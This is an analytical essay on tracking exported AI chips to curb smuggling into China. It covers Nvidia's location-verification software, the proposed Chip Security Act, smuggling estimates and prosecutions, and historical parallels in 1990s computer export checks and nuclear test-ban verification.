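Foster's claim is plausible mainly because Nvidia had already built a location feature. The company confirmed this in December 2025, three months before the association called the mandates potentially infeasible. But when MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, could prevent smuggling, the company did not answer directly and instead sent the statement about a drop in the bucket.

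### Nvidia starts requiring tracking itself

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which it described as a secure tool for verifying the identity and location of products for BIS audits. Nvidia also requires cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme if they want official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

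The software relies partly on communication delays to judge whether a chip is at its authorised site, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). These delays are stronger evidence than a location the customer typed in at enrolment.

Nvidia's requirement is narrower than a law would be. More than 100,000 data centre chips currently use Fleet Intelligence, equal to about one in 200 of the frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. Many of the others are in the United States or come from other manufacturers, so the requirement would not apply to them. It also leaves out foreign buyers that are not neoclouds, such as a shell company that claims to be building a data centre for its own use. Nvidia gave no start date (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026), and it can drop its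 own sales conditions at any time.

Engineering progress explains part of the change, since Fleet Intelligence only became generally available in May, but politics probably explains more. Huang had briefly resigned in November amid reports about ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation over chip smuggling. Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business. Nvidia announced the tracking requirement, along with a new chief compliance officer, the day before Huang was due to face questions in Congress. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the overhaul as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

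The announcement does not endorse the Chip Security Act. It supports legislation to confirm new federal rules on remote access to chips, but on smuggling it offers only to work with Congress and the administration. Nvidia may prefer a programme it controls to one that Commerce designs. It might also hope that a voluntary programme will influence which mechanisms Commerce later accepts.

### Huang before the Senate

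According to *Huang declines Senate testimony on Nvidia China chip sales* (Stan, 2026), Huang declined an invitation in June 2026 to testify in the Senate about chip sales to China and offered a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead. On 3 December he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. He told Scott that smugglers were, regrettably, getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

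Nvidia said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling, called the amount insignificant in October 2026, and expressed regret in December. None of these statements was about whether location checks work, but the testimony removes the simplest argument against the bill, that there was no smuggling to stop.

The senators were also interested in more than location. In his opening statement, Scott named smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check can help with the first two but not with remote access, because a Chinese company can rent chips that stay in the Malaysian data centre where they are supposed to be.

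### Telling technical objections from commercial ones

Several of the industry's objections can be sorted by the kind of evidence that would settle them:

| Objection | Kind | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the checks against dishonest owners | Technical | A funded attempt to defeat them |
| Tracking software could give attackers a way in | Technical | An independent security review |
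| The mandate may be infeasible | Technical in form, possibly commercial in motive | Whether companies already do the same thing when it suits them |
| Foreign customers will distrust American chips | Commercial | Sales figures where sellers already require tracking |
| Smuggling is too small to matter | Factual, about the need for a law | Location data from exported chips |

The infeasibility objection is the most doubtful, and not only because of what Foster says he heard. Nvidia is now requiring foreign customers to verify where their chips are, with software it began building before the mandate had passed any committee. Some chipmakers may still be unable to meet some versions of the bill, but it is hard to believe that Nvidia, the largest, could not meet the version that allows audits.

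An objector's requests can also help show whether technical readiness is the real concern. Someone worried that a system is untested should want a test and be able to say what result would be good enough. Trade associations have instead asked for validation at a global scale before any mandate. They would be more convincing if they offered a few hundred chips and some engineers for a trial in which testers try to defeat the system. If they still call the mandate infeasible after reading a final text that allows audits, that would suggest their real objection is something other than feasibility.

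Nvidia and its competitors gain from delay, since they make money on chips that are later smuggled, but the technical problems they raise can still be real even if they raise them to protect sales. Nobody has published a test in which someone tries to defeat the location checks, so Congress would be legislating without knowing how much it costs to evade them. The sensible response is to run such tests while Commerce writes the rules, which the one-year deadline leaves time for.

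### Is the bill too weak?

Some critics think the bill asks for too little. Rehman objects that it calls for "periodic" audits, which don't have to be random or at short notice. An operator who knows the date can move chips back before the visit or hide the ones that should not be there. The objection seems right, and it matters more because Commerce could choose audits as the only mechanism. Announced annual visits would be much less useful than frequent pings, even though both would satisfy the bill.

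Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long and assumes that industry pressure lengthened them. That may be true, but part of the change could reflect the time needed to make a rule. A federal agency would struggle to consult other departments and the public, write a final rule and give companies time to comply, all within 180 days.

At the estimated 2024–2025 pace of about 600 chips a day, smugglers would bring about 110,000 more chips into China during the extra six months. A faster deadline could have prevented only some of this, since no mandate would stop all smuggling. Chips exported before the deadline would also lack the new mechanism.

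Rehman also considers it a weakness that the bill allows Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip but doesn't require it. Such a record would help investigators now and give verifiers of a later treaty a starting point for finding undeclared chips.

Foster also intends to introduce a bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and a check that the licence is valid before the chip could connect. This would be a much bigger technical step than checking location. The case that the technology is ready is also weaker, because a failed licence check could disable an honest customer's data centre rather than just give an investigator a lead.

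### Where the administration stands

The administration had not stated a public view of the three bills by mid-July 2026, and it seems to have said nothing specific about the Chip Security Act since. Its other actions are mixed evidence of its position. It sided with Nvidia against the Gain AI Act in 2025 and still allows sales of Nvidia's H200, one generation behind Blackwell, to China case by case.

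But the United States can also tighten controls quickly. On 16 November 2026, BIS announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, and it took effect three days later. Overseas data centres now need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of processing power, equal to roughly 750 H100s.

BIS could also have acted without waiting for Congress, because it can already make location reports a condition of an export licence. Such a condition would have been a start, although unlike the bill it would miss exports that need no licence. BIS has not imposed it on all licences, which suggests that the executive branch has been part of the obstacle, along with Congress. A lack of staff to follow up on the reports may be another reason.

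President Trump has publicly supported Huang and called him twice during his short absence from Nvidia, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. This support suggests that senators who want a strict mandate cannot assume the administration will be enthusiastic about one. It does not show that the White House opposes location checks, which Nvidia itself now requires of some customers.

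Their committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. If the bill becomes law in its March form, Lutnick's department will decide whether exporters must use pings or may rely on periodic audits.

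## What happened when governments did order checks on exported computers?

In a 1997 law, Congress required the Commerce Department to visit every computer above a set level of computing power that American companies sold to any of 50 listed countries. The visits needed no new technology, since an official only had to find the machine, read its serial number and look around. Even so, the department completed only 27% of the visits due for the first year's exports, and in China it visited one computer out of 191.

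### From safeguard plans to compulsory visits

In the 1980s, US officials attached safeguard plans to supercomputer exports, and the Commerce Department still used such plans in the late 1990s. The buyer agreed to safeguards that Commerce required, and the buyer's government sometimes certified the plan too, according to *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Such plans suit a market with few sales, because officials have to negotiate each plan and then follow up on it.

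In 1996 the government stopped requiring licences for most civilian buyers. In the 50 listed countries, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, the limit for exports without a licence was 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers. The exporter decided whether a buyer was civilian or military. An earlier GAO report noted that this was especially hard to judge in China, and that the government had received incomplete records of the buyers. In 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence.

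Congress responded through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that may now carry the Chip Security Act. Exporters had to notify Commerce before selling a computer of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a listed country. If Commerce or another reviewing agency objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Commerce also had to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it arrived.

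The notification system worked fairly well. Exporters sent 938 notifications in the first 13 months. Agencies reviewed them from offices in Washington and objected to 101. Commerce later licensed 16 of those sales and refused six. It returned the other 79 applications without a decision, which in effect blocked the sales.

The visits depended on other governments, and the results varied widely:

| Destination | Computers exported, Nov. 1997 to Nov. 1998 | Visits completed | Share visited |
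|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| All others | 55 | 20 | 36% |

China refused visits to 105 of the computers on grounds of sovereignty, because they had arrived before June 1998, when the two governments agreed on a non-binding arrangement for such checks. Another 82 arrived later but lacked the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement called for. Commerce did not require exporters to obtain that certificate until February 1999, 15 months after the law took effect. The first group is a clear case of a host country withholding consent. Commerce shares the blame for the second, since it could have changed its rules sooner.

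Commerce was also short of staff. It typically sent two agents abroad for two or three weeks at a time, and they also had to vet future buyers and explain the rules to local businesses. Commerce told GAO that the compulsory visits were taking people away from investigations. GAO replied that Commerce could not name any other check it had missed as a result.

All 104 completed visits had favourable results. But another visit, which Commerce had not yet closed, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers illegally to a military user. GAO said in 2000, in testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, that visits helped to detect and deter the physical diversion of computers but did not verify what anyone used them for.

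Consent was still a problem in 2008, when GAO found that Commerce had no agreement with China on visits to a group of pre-approved buyers, according to eWeek. Commerce replied that it could use a classified agreement from 2004.

### A threshold that would not stay put

The law also fixed in place a number that ordinary computers were about to overtake. The executive branch raised its own limits in July 1999, but it could not change the rule on visits:

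| Rule for the 50 listed countries | Limit before July 1999 | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for civilian buyers | 7,000 MTOPS | 12,300 MTOPS |
| Licence for military buyers | 2,000 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS |
| Advance notification | 2,000 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS |
| Compulsory visit | 2,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |

Commerce therefore had to send officials to inspect computers less than a third as powerful as those exporters would have to report. It warned that rising power and falling prices would soon make it impossible to visit them all. GAO pointed out that Commerce had no analysis of when that would happen, but the number of visits required was clearly going to grow, because a fixed threshold covers more machines every year.

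The president had to justify each increase in the threshold to Congress, and GAO's follow-up report found that the July 1999 justification met only two of the law's three requirements. Judging by its title in a list of GAO publications, a 2006 report criticized a later justification on similar grounds.

Members of Congress proposed opposite remedies. The *Supercomputer Post-shipment Verification Act of 1999*, a House bill, would have banned computer exports to certain countries until Commerce carried out the law. Two years later, members of both chambers introduced bills to repeal the requirement for visits (Congressional Research Service, 2003). None of these bills became law, and Congress would not fund the visits either, so the unworkable requirement remained in force.

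### Estimating how many AI chips smugglers move

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicted that smugglers would be able to move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year (CNAS 2023). Its median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 was 140,000 (CNAS 2025). That estimate was based partly on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for banned chips and implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS considered the marketplace data patchy and probably unreliable.

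Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) produced the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. It counted both the chips that left legitimate supply chains and the chips that reached users in China. The two counts should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip goes through both steps.

For the first step, Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000 in total. Many were newer models, so together the chips had the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. For the second step, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer.

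| Method | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges are wide mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's guess is 25%, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If investigators had confirmed 200,000 smuggled chips, for example, a 10% detection rate would mean a true total of 2 million, and an 80% rate would mean 250,000. The two methods also share some evidence, and the same chips may appear in both counts, so their rough agreement is weaker support for the estimates than agreement between independent methods would be.

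The median estimate of smuggled computing power is about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's, which makes it hard to accept Nvidia's description of smuggling as a drop in the bucket. Trade records also suggest substantial smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap isn't conclusive, because countries don't always record trade in the same way.

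### Dummy servers and missing chips

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. The larger concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, one of its founders, along with a manager in Taiwan and a broker, Willy Sun. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. A shipping firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, including about $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025.

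According to the indictment, the group also prepared for inspections by filling the buyer's storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, before Supermicro's own auditors came in August 2025. It allegedly reused some of them later for a visit by the Commerce Department. Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, then moved them onto the dummies. Commerce's inspectors were under instructions to record a computer's serial number in 1998, and serial number stickers were still easy to fake in 2025.

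Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the manager has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Taiwan has separately indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia, for allegedly forging documents to hide exports of AI servers (report quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*).

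The other large case involves Megaspeed, the Singaporean company linked to Huang's brief resignation. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, although some attempts to inspect shipments had been refused, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

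Smaller prosecutions are becoming common. In the same month as the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors charged three people over a plan to send servers to China through Thailand. One had ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million. Nvidia told CRN that its own checks had stopped those buyers from getting any Nvidia chips from the company. In October prosecutors charged a Californian with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. Investigators can evidently catch smugglers, but often only after the chips have gone.

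### Visits that nobody followed up

The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, still relies on end-use checks, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether an exported item is at the licensed location and used as the licence allows. The department's Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined checks on all kinds of goods sent to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. BIS approved 642 visits for 9.3 million exports, or one for about every 14,600, and never more than 238 in a single year.

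That ratio exaggerates the problem, because BIS picks shipments it considers risky and most exports are presumably harmless. BIS also lost track of visits it had already decided to make, which is more worrying. Officials never carried out 23 of them and did not close the files on another 76 on time. Half of those 76 stayed open for more than a year.

Because of the delays, staff never opened the investigation that an unfavourable result should have triggered in five cases, and in 13 they left a buyer off the watch list after an unsatisfactory check. The bureau's software cannot send reminders about overdue visits, so supervisors have to look through the files one at a time, and managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors.

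BIS agreed to fix the process but rejected the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, because visits are only one part of enforcement. That objection has some merit, since federal agents can also investigate and make arrests, and BIS put a hold on shipments to Supermicro's suspicious customer well before the indictment. The audit also does not directly cover Southeast Asia, where most of the diverted AI chips seem to have gone first. But BIS mislaid 99 of 642 files, so it would struggle to handle thousands of new leads from a chip-tracking system.

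### What automatic location checks would have changed

The failures since 1997 had different causes, and pings would have helped with only some of them:

| What went wrong | Main cause | Would pings have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| China refused visits to 105 computers | Host-country consent | Very little, because the computers were in China legally |
| 82 computers lacked Chinese certificates | Consent, and slow US rule-making | Very little, for the same reason |
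| A distributor resold two computers to a military user | Officials could not see the resale | Only if the computers moved far enough |
| Dummy servers stood in for real ones | Officials could not tell where the real ones were | A lot |
| 50,000 Megaspeed chips are unaccounted for | Same, plus limited access | A lot |
| BIS did not make or follow up some visits | Administrative capacity | No, and more leads would add to the backlog |

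A dummy server cannot sign a reply, and the real chips in China would have replied too slowly or not at all. BIS could have noticed, months before anyone visited, that thousands of chips were not responding. The smugglers would likely have said the servers were still in their boxes, so a tracking rule needs a limit on how long a new chip can go without responding. An inspector could also open a few boxes at random, plug the servers in and have the chips sign a message, which is much harder to fake than a sticker.

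Location checks are much less useful for chips that China is allowed to have, such as some of Nvidia's H200s. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* warns that the conditions on those sales may be hard to enforce because BIS lacks resources and has no jurisdiction in China. A ping might confirm that an H200 was in China, but not that it was in a civilian laboratory rather than a military one nearby. To check that, BIS would need to visit the site, which would require China's permission, as it did in 1998.

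Pings also would not stop a government from changing its mind about sales. The US government restricted exports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Congress is now asking whether officials ignored warnings about Megaspeed or failed to pass them on. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator wants the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which could show what the company knew. If the letters contain clear warnings, people failed to act on what they already knew, and better tracking would have added little.

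Administrative capacity is only partly a separate constraint from technology and political will, because much of it depends on money, which is a matter of will. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that BIS needs more staff, including officials posted to hubs such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and that this is a better use of effort than adding new functions to chips. By the paper's own figures, a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is less than 3% of the budget that BIS has requested for 2027, so the two don't compete much for funds. Paying people to act on what the servers report is the larger expense.

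Even with more money, BIS would need time to train investigators and replace its case-tracking system, and a larger agency could still lose files without supervision. Capacity is therefore a constraint in its own right for a mandate that starts within a year, but over five years it depends mainly on whether governments choose to build it.

### Paying insiders to report smuggling

Congress is also considering the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report export violations and needs no new hardware. The Senate passed it unanimously on 20 May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, and the sponsors were still seeking a full House vote in late May.

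The bill would require BIS to set up a secure website for reports and to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible one. An informant whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The bill would also keep informants' names confidential and bar employers from punishing them. Its sponsors modelled it on the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for reporting financial fraud.

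Smuggling on the scale of the Supermicro case involves many potential informants, because people have to place the orders, forge the papers, repack the boxes and build the dummies. They may know things that no ping can reveal, such as who the real customer is, and they can report on chips sold years before any tracking rule.

How many whistleblowers come forward will depend on the size of the fines. In 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran and paid the Justice Department $150,000 (Fortune, 2026). A 30 per cent reward would have been $45,000, which is not much for someone who might never work in the industry again. On a $100 million fine, it would be $30 million. A shell company with no assets may pay nothing, so the reward is most attractive when a large manufacturer or distributor has broken the law. Many people who handle smuggled servers live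 in Taiwan, Malaysia or China, where an American ban on retaliation may not protect them.

The 60-day deadline would put more pressure on BIS, which has left some of its own checks open for years. Under the bill, fines fund the rewards, but informants' reports will need investigators as soon as they arrive, long before any fines come in.

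## In arms control, which came first, the technology or the agreement?

In 1998, US officials who wanted to check American computers in China knew how to inspect them but lacked permission. Rival states have a longer record of checking each other's weapons, and there the obstacle was sometimes technical and sometimes political. When the first serious talks on a test ban began in 1958, seismologists could not reliably recognise underground nuclear tests. By the late 1960s they could, but by then the nuclear powers wanted to keep testing.

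### An argument about the order

In the 1950s, fallout from open-air nuclear tests alarmed people around the world. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they were willing to discuss a ban, but they disagreed about what should come first. According to Allan Krass's 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the Americans considered a promise to disarm an empty gesture without controls, while the Soviets thought checking military activities before anyone had disarmed was much the same as spying.

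In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused because he considered a test ban a political matter, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). He agreed a month later, but the Soviets still thought the experts would work out the details of a treaty that was already coming, while the Americans wanted to know whether a treaty was feasible at all.

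The experts had very little data. Tests in the air or the sea are fairly easy to detect, but an underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Only one fully contained underground nuclear test had taken place, with a force of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton equals 1,000 tons of TNT). To tell explosions from earthquakes, the experts relied on whether the ground first moved up or down, a method that later proved very unreliable. They recommended a network of about 170 monitoring posts, which they expected to identify 90% of underground events of 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, between 20 and 100 a year.

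New American tests in October 1958 made the task look much harder. The US government now thought the network would be reliable only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes, underestimated what a good network could detect, and misjudged how strongly an explosion of a given size shakes the ground.

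That last error mattered because in 1960 the United States proposed to ban only those underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. Richards and Zavales give the formula that Romney apparently used and two that seismologists published later, where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons:

| Formula | Where it applies | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y (used in 1960) | Nevada | 19 kilotons |
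| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y (1981) | Nevada | About 10 kilotons |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y (1992) | The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan | 2.5 kilotons |

The Soviets accepted the threshold in March 1960, on condition that both sides also paused smaller tests. This brought the Americans close to a treaty that would have restricted Soviet testing far more than they realised. But in May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ruined the summit where the leaders might have settled the remaining points.

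Meanwhile, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without any verification system, and the moratorium held for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists three persistent problems in the talks during that time: technical uncertainty about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to look better than the other in public.

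### Three inspections or seven

After the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, both leaders wanted an agreement more urgently. The dispute narrowed to how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* and Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents, record how the positions moved:

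| Date | United States wanted | Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | Up to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

In April 1963 a newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a Western compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year. According to Burr and Montford, President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five a year if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work.

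Better science explains part of the drop in American demands. In 1960 the US government wanted to inspect about 30% of unidentified events, which it thought would mean 20 visits. By 1962 it expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75. Three visits would have covered 20% to 30% of those, close to the original standard. But by then the United States had dropped the 4.75 threshold and wanted to ban all tests, so inspectors would also have had to consider smaller, more numerous tremors.

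Seismology could not determine whether three visits or seven were enough. Suppose there are 15 unidentified events in a year, inspectors choose among them at random, and a visit to the site of a secret test always exposes it. The chance of catching a cheat is then:

| Inspections | One secret test | Three secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 52% |
| 7 | 47% | 88% |

Someone still has to decide whether a 20% risk of exposure would deter a Soviet leader and whether one undetected test would matter. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes both as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

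A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. The American negotiator Arthur Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten inspections in informal conversations with a Soviet minister. No interpreter was present, and the Soviets came away believing he had offered two to four, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American history. Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer, but was told there had been none.

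Khrushchev also had a reason to keep inspectors out that was unrelated to cheating on a test ban. In memoirs quoted by Burr and Montford, he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff believed the United States needed to keep testing to stay ahead. Richards and Zavales doubt the Senate would have approved a complete ban even if the two leaders had agreed on the number of inspections.

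In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, and negotiators in Moscow agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty after ten days of talks. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect the other's explosions with its own instruments. It provides for no inspections and mentions no verification system. The negotiators left out underground tests, and over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them.

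In 1963, both inadequate technology and a lack of political will were obstacles to a complete nuclear test ban. The better seismology available a few years later would have removed the opponents' best argument, but the military would still have wanted to keep testing.

### Research that arrived after the deal

The failed talks led the US government to fund the missing science. In September 1959 the Defense Department started Project Vela to detect nuclear explosions and tell them apart from earthquakes. Until then, the government had spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology in the United States. Seismology spending under Vela and related work came to $202 million before 1970, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The programme also developed satellites to watch for explosions in space,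 and this work began before there was any treaty to verify, according to Sandia Lab News.

Vela set up about 125 standard seismic stations, most of them outside the United States. Their records helped seismologists perfect a much better way to tell explosions from earthquakes. Both send waves through the Earth's interior and along its surface, but when their interior waves are equally strong, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger.

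Seismologists found that they could identify 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 and above as earthquakes from location alone, because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be tests. They could identify the other 10% from their surface waves. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the network of 170 posts.

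### Sixteen years to ratify a treaty

In 1974, even with better monitoring available, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed only to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, not to ban them completely. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty set the limit at 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it until 1990, because they disagreed about how to measure the size of each other's explosions.

The disagreement had a real technical basis. According to the 1992 formula, a legal 150-kiloton test at the Soviet site would register a magnitude of

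4.45 + 0.75 × log 150 = 6.08.

An analyst who used the 1981 Nevada formula to convert a magnitude of 6.08 into a yield would get about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviets were cheating by a wide margin. American analysts knew that the two sites differed, but they argued for years about how large a correction to make.

In 1987 specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to resolve the problem, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They decided that each country would set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site, where the other's scientists would measure it. The American blast took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet one in Kazakhstan four weeks later. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* put the cost of the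 Nevada test at $25 million and said its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring equipment.

The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens shows how big the explosion was. After the second blast, the White House said the method was effective and did not intrude on other activities (Reagan Library, 1988). The two governments then agreed on a verification protocol, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

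In *The politics of verification*, Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) argue that opponents of a complete test ban had exaggerated the weaknesses of seismic monitoring, and that the main obstacle was the unwillingness of several US administrations to stop developing new weapon designs. The outcome fits their account fairly well, although the experiment may appear to have made the agreement possible. It solved the measurement problem for a treaty that let both countries go on testing, and did so only after Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, had improved relations.

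### A working network and no treaty

While negotiations on a complete ban were stalled, an international group of scientists prepared for one. Sweden proposed the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976 as a way to make at least partial progress, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019). Its members, mostly seismologists, worked for 20 years under the disarmament conference in Geneva. They first specified what a global monitoring system would need. They then exchanged data in large trials, starting in 1984, and tested a worldwide network from 1995.

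The group could do this during some of the worst years of the Cold War partly because it did not have to decide whether there should be a ban. When governments began negotiating one in January 1994, they could draw on designs that scientists from both blocs had already tested. Under their mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, they had to take the group's work into account. They finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

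The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and the United States, China and several others have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and *Proceedings December 2025* (2026) describes a continuing American debate about whether to reconsider. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet most of the treaty's 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories are running, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

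For underground tests, the binding constraint changed over time:

| Period | Monitoring | Governments | What bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1963 | Inadequate, though better than most advisers thought | Leaders interested, but powerful opposition at home | Both |
| Late 1960s to early 1990s | As good as the United States had wanted in 1963 | Wanted to keep testing | Political will |
| 1994–1996 | Designed and partly tested in advance | Ready to negotiate | Neither |
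| Since 1996 | A working global network | Too few ratifications | Political will |

### Who decides what is adequate?

The table depends on a judgement about when monitoring became good enough. Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that no instrument can settle that. Technical evidence shows what a system can detect and how often it raises false alarms, but governments decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Krass similarly wrote in the SIPRI book that there is no general answer to how much verification is enough.

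In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) found that states agree on verification when the important players want a treaty and think the drawbacks of its checks are acceptable. Players who do not want a treaty use the difficulties of verification to block it. Her study ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete test ban was not a priority even if satisfactory verification were possible.

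The long dispute over muffled tests is a good check on this argument. In 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, showed that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less. He calculated that the signal could shrink by a factor of up to 300. RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* concluded in 1960 that a country could probably hide a 20-kiloton test from the proposed monitoring network by using a cavity no bigger than some that already existed.

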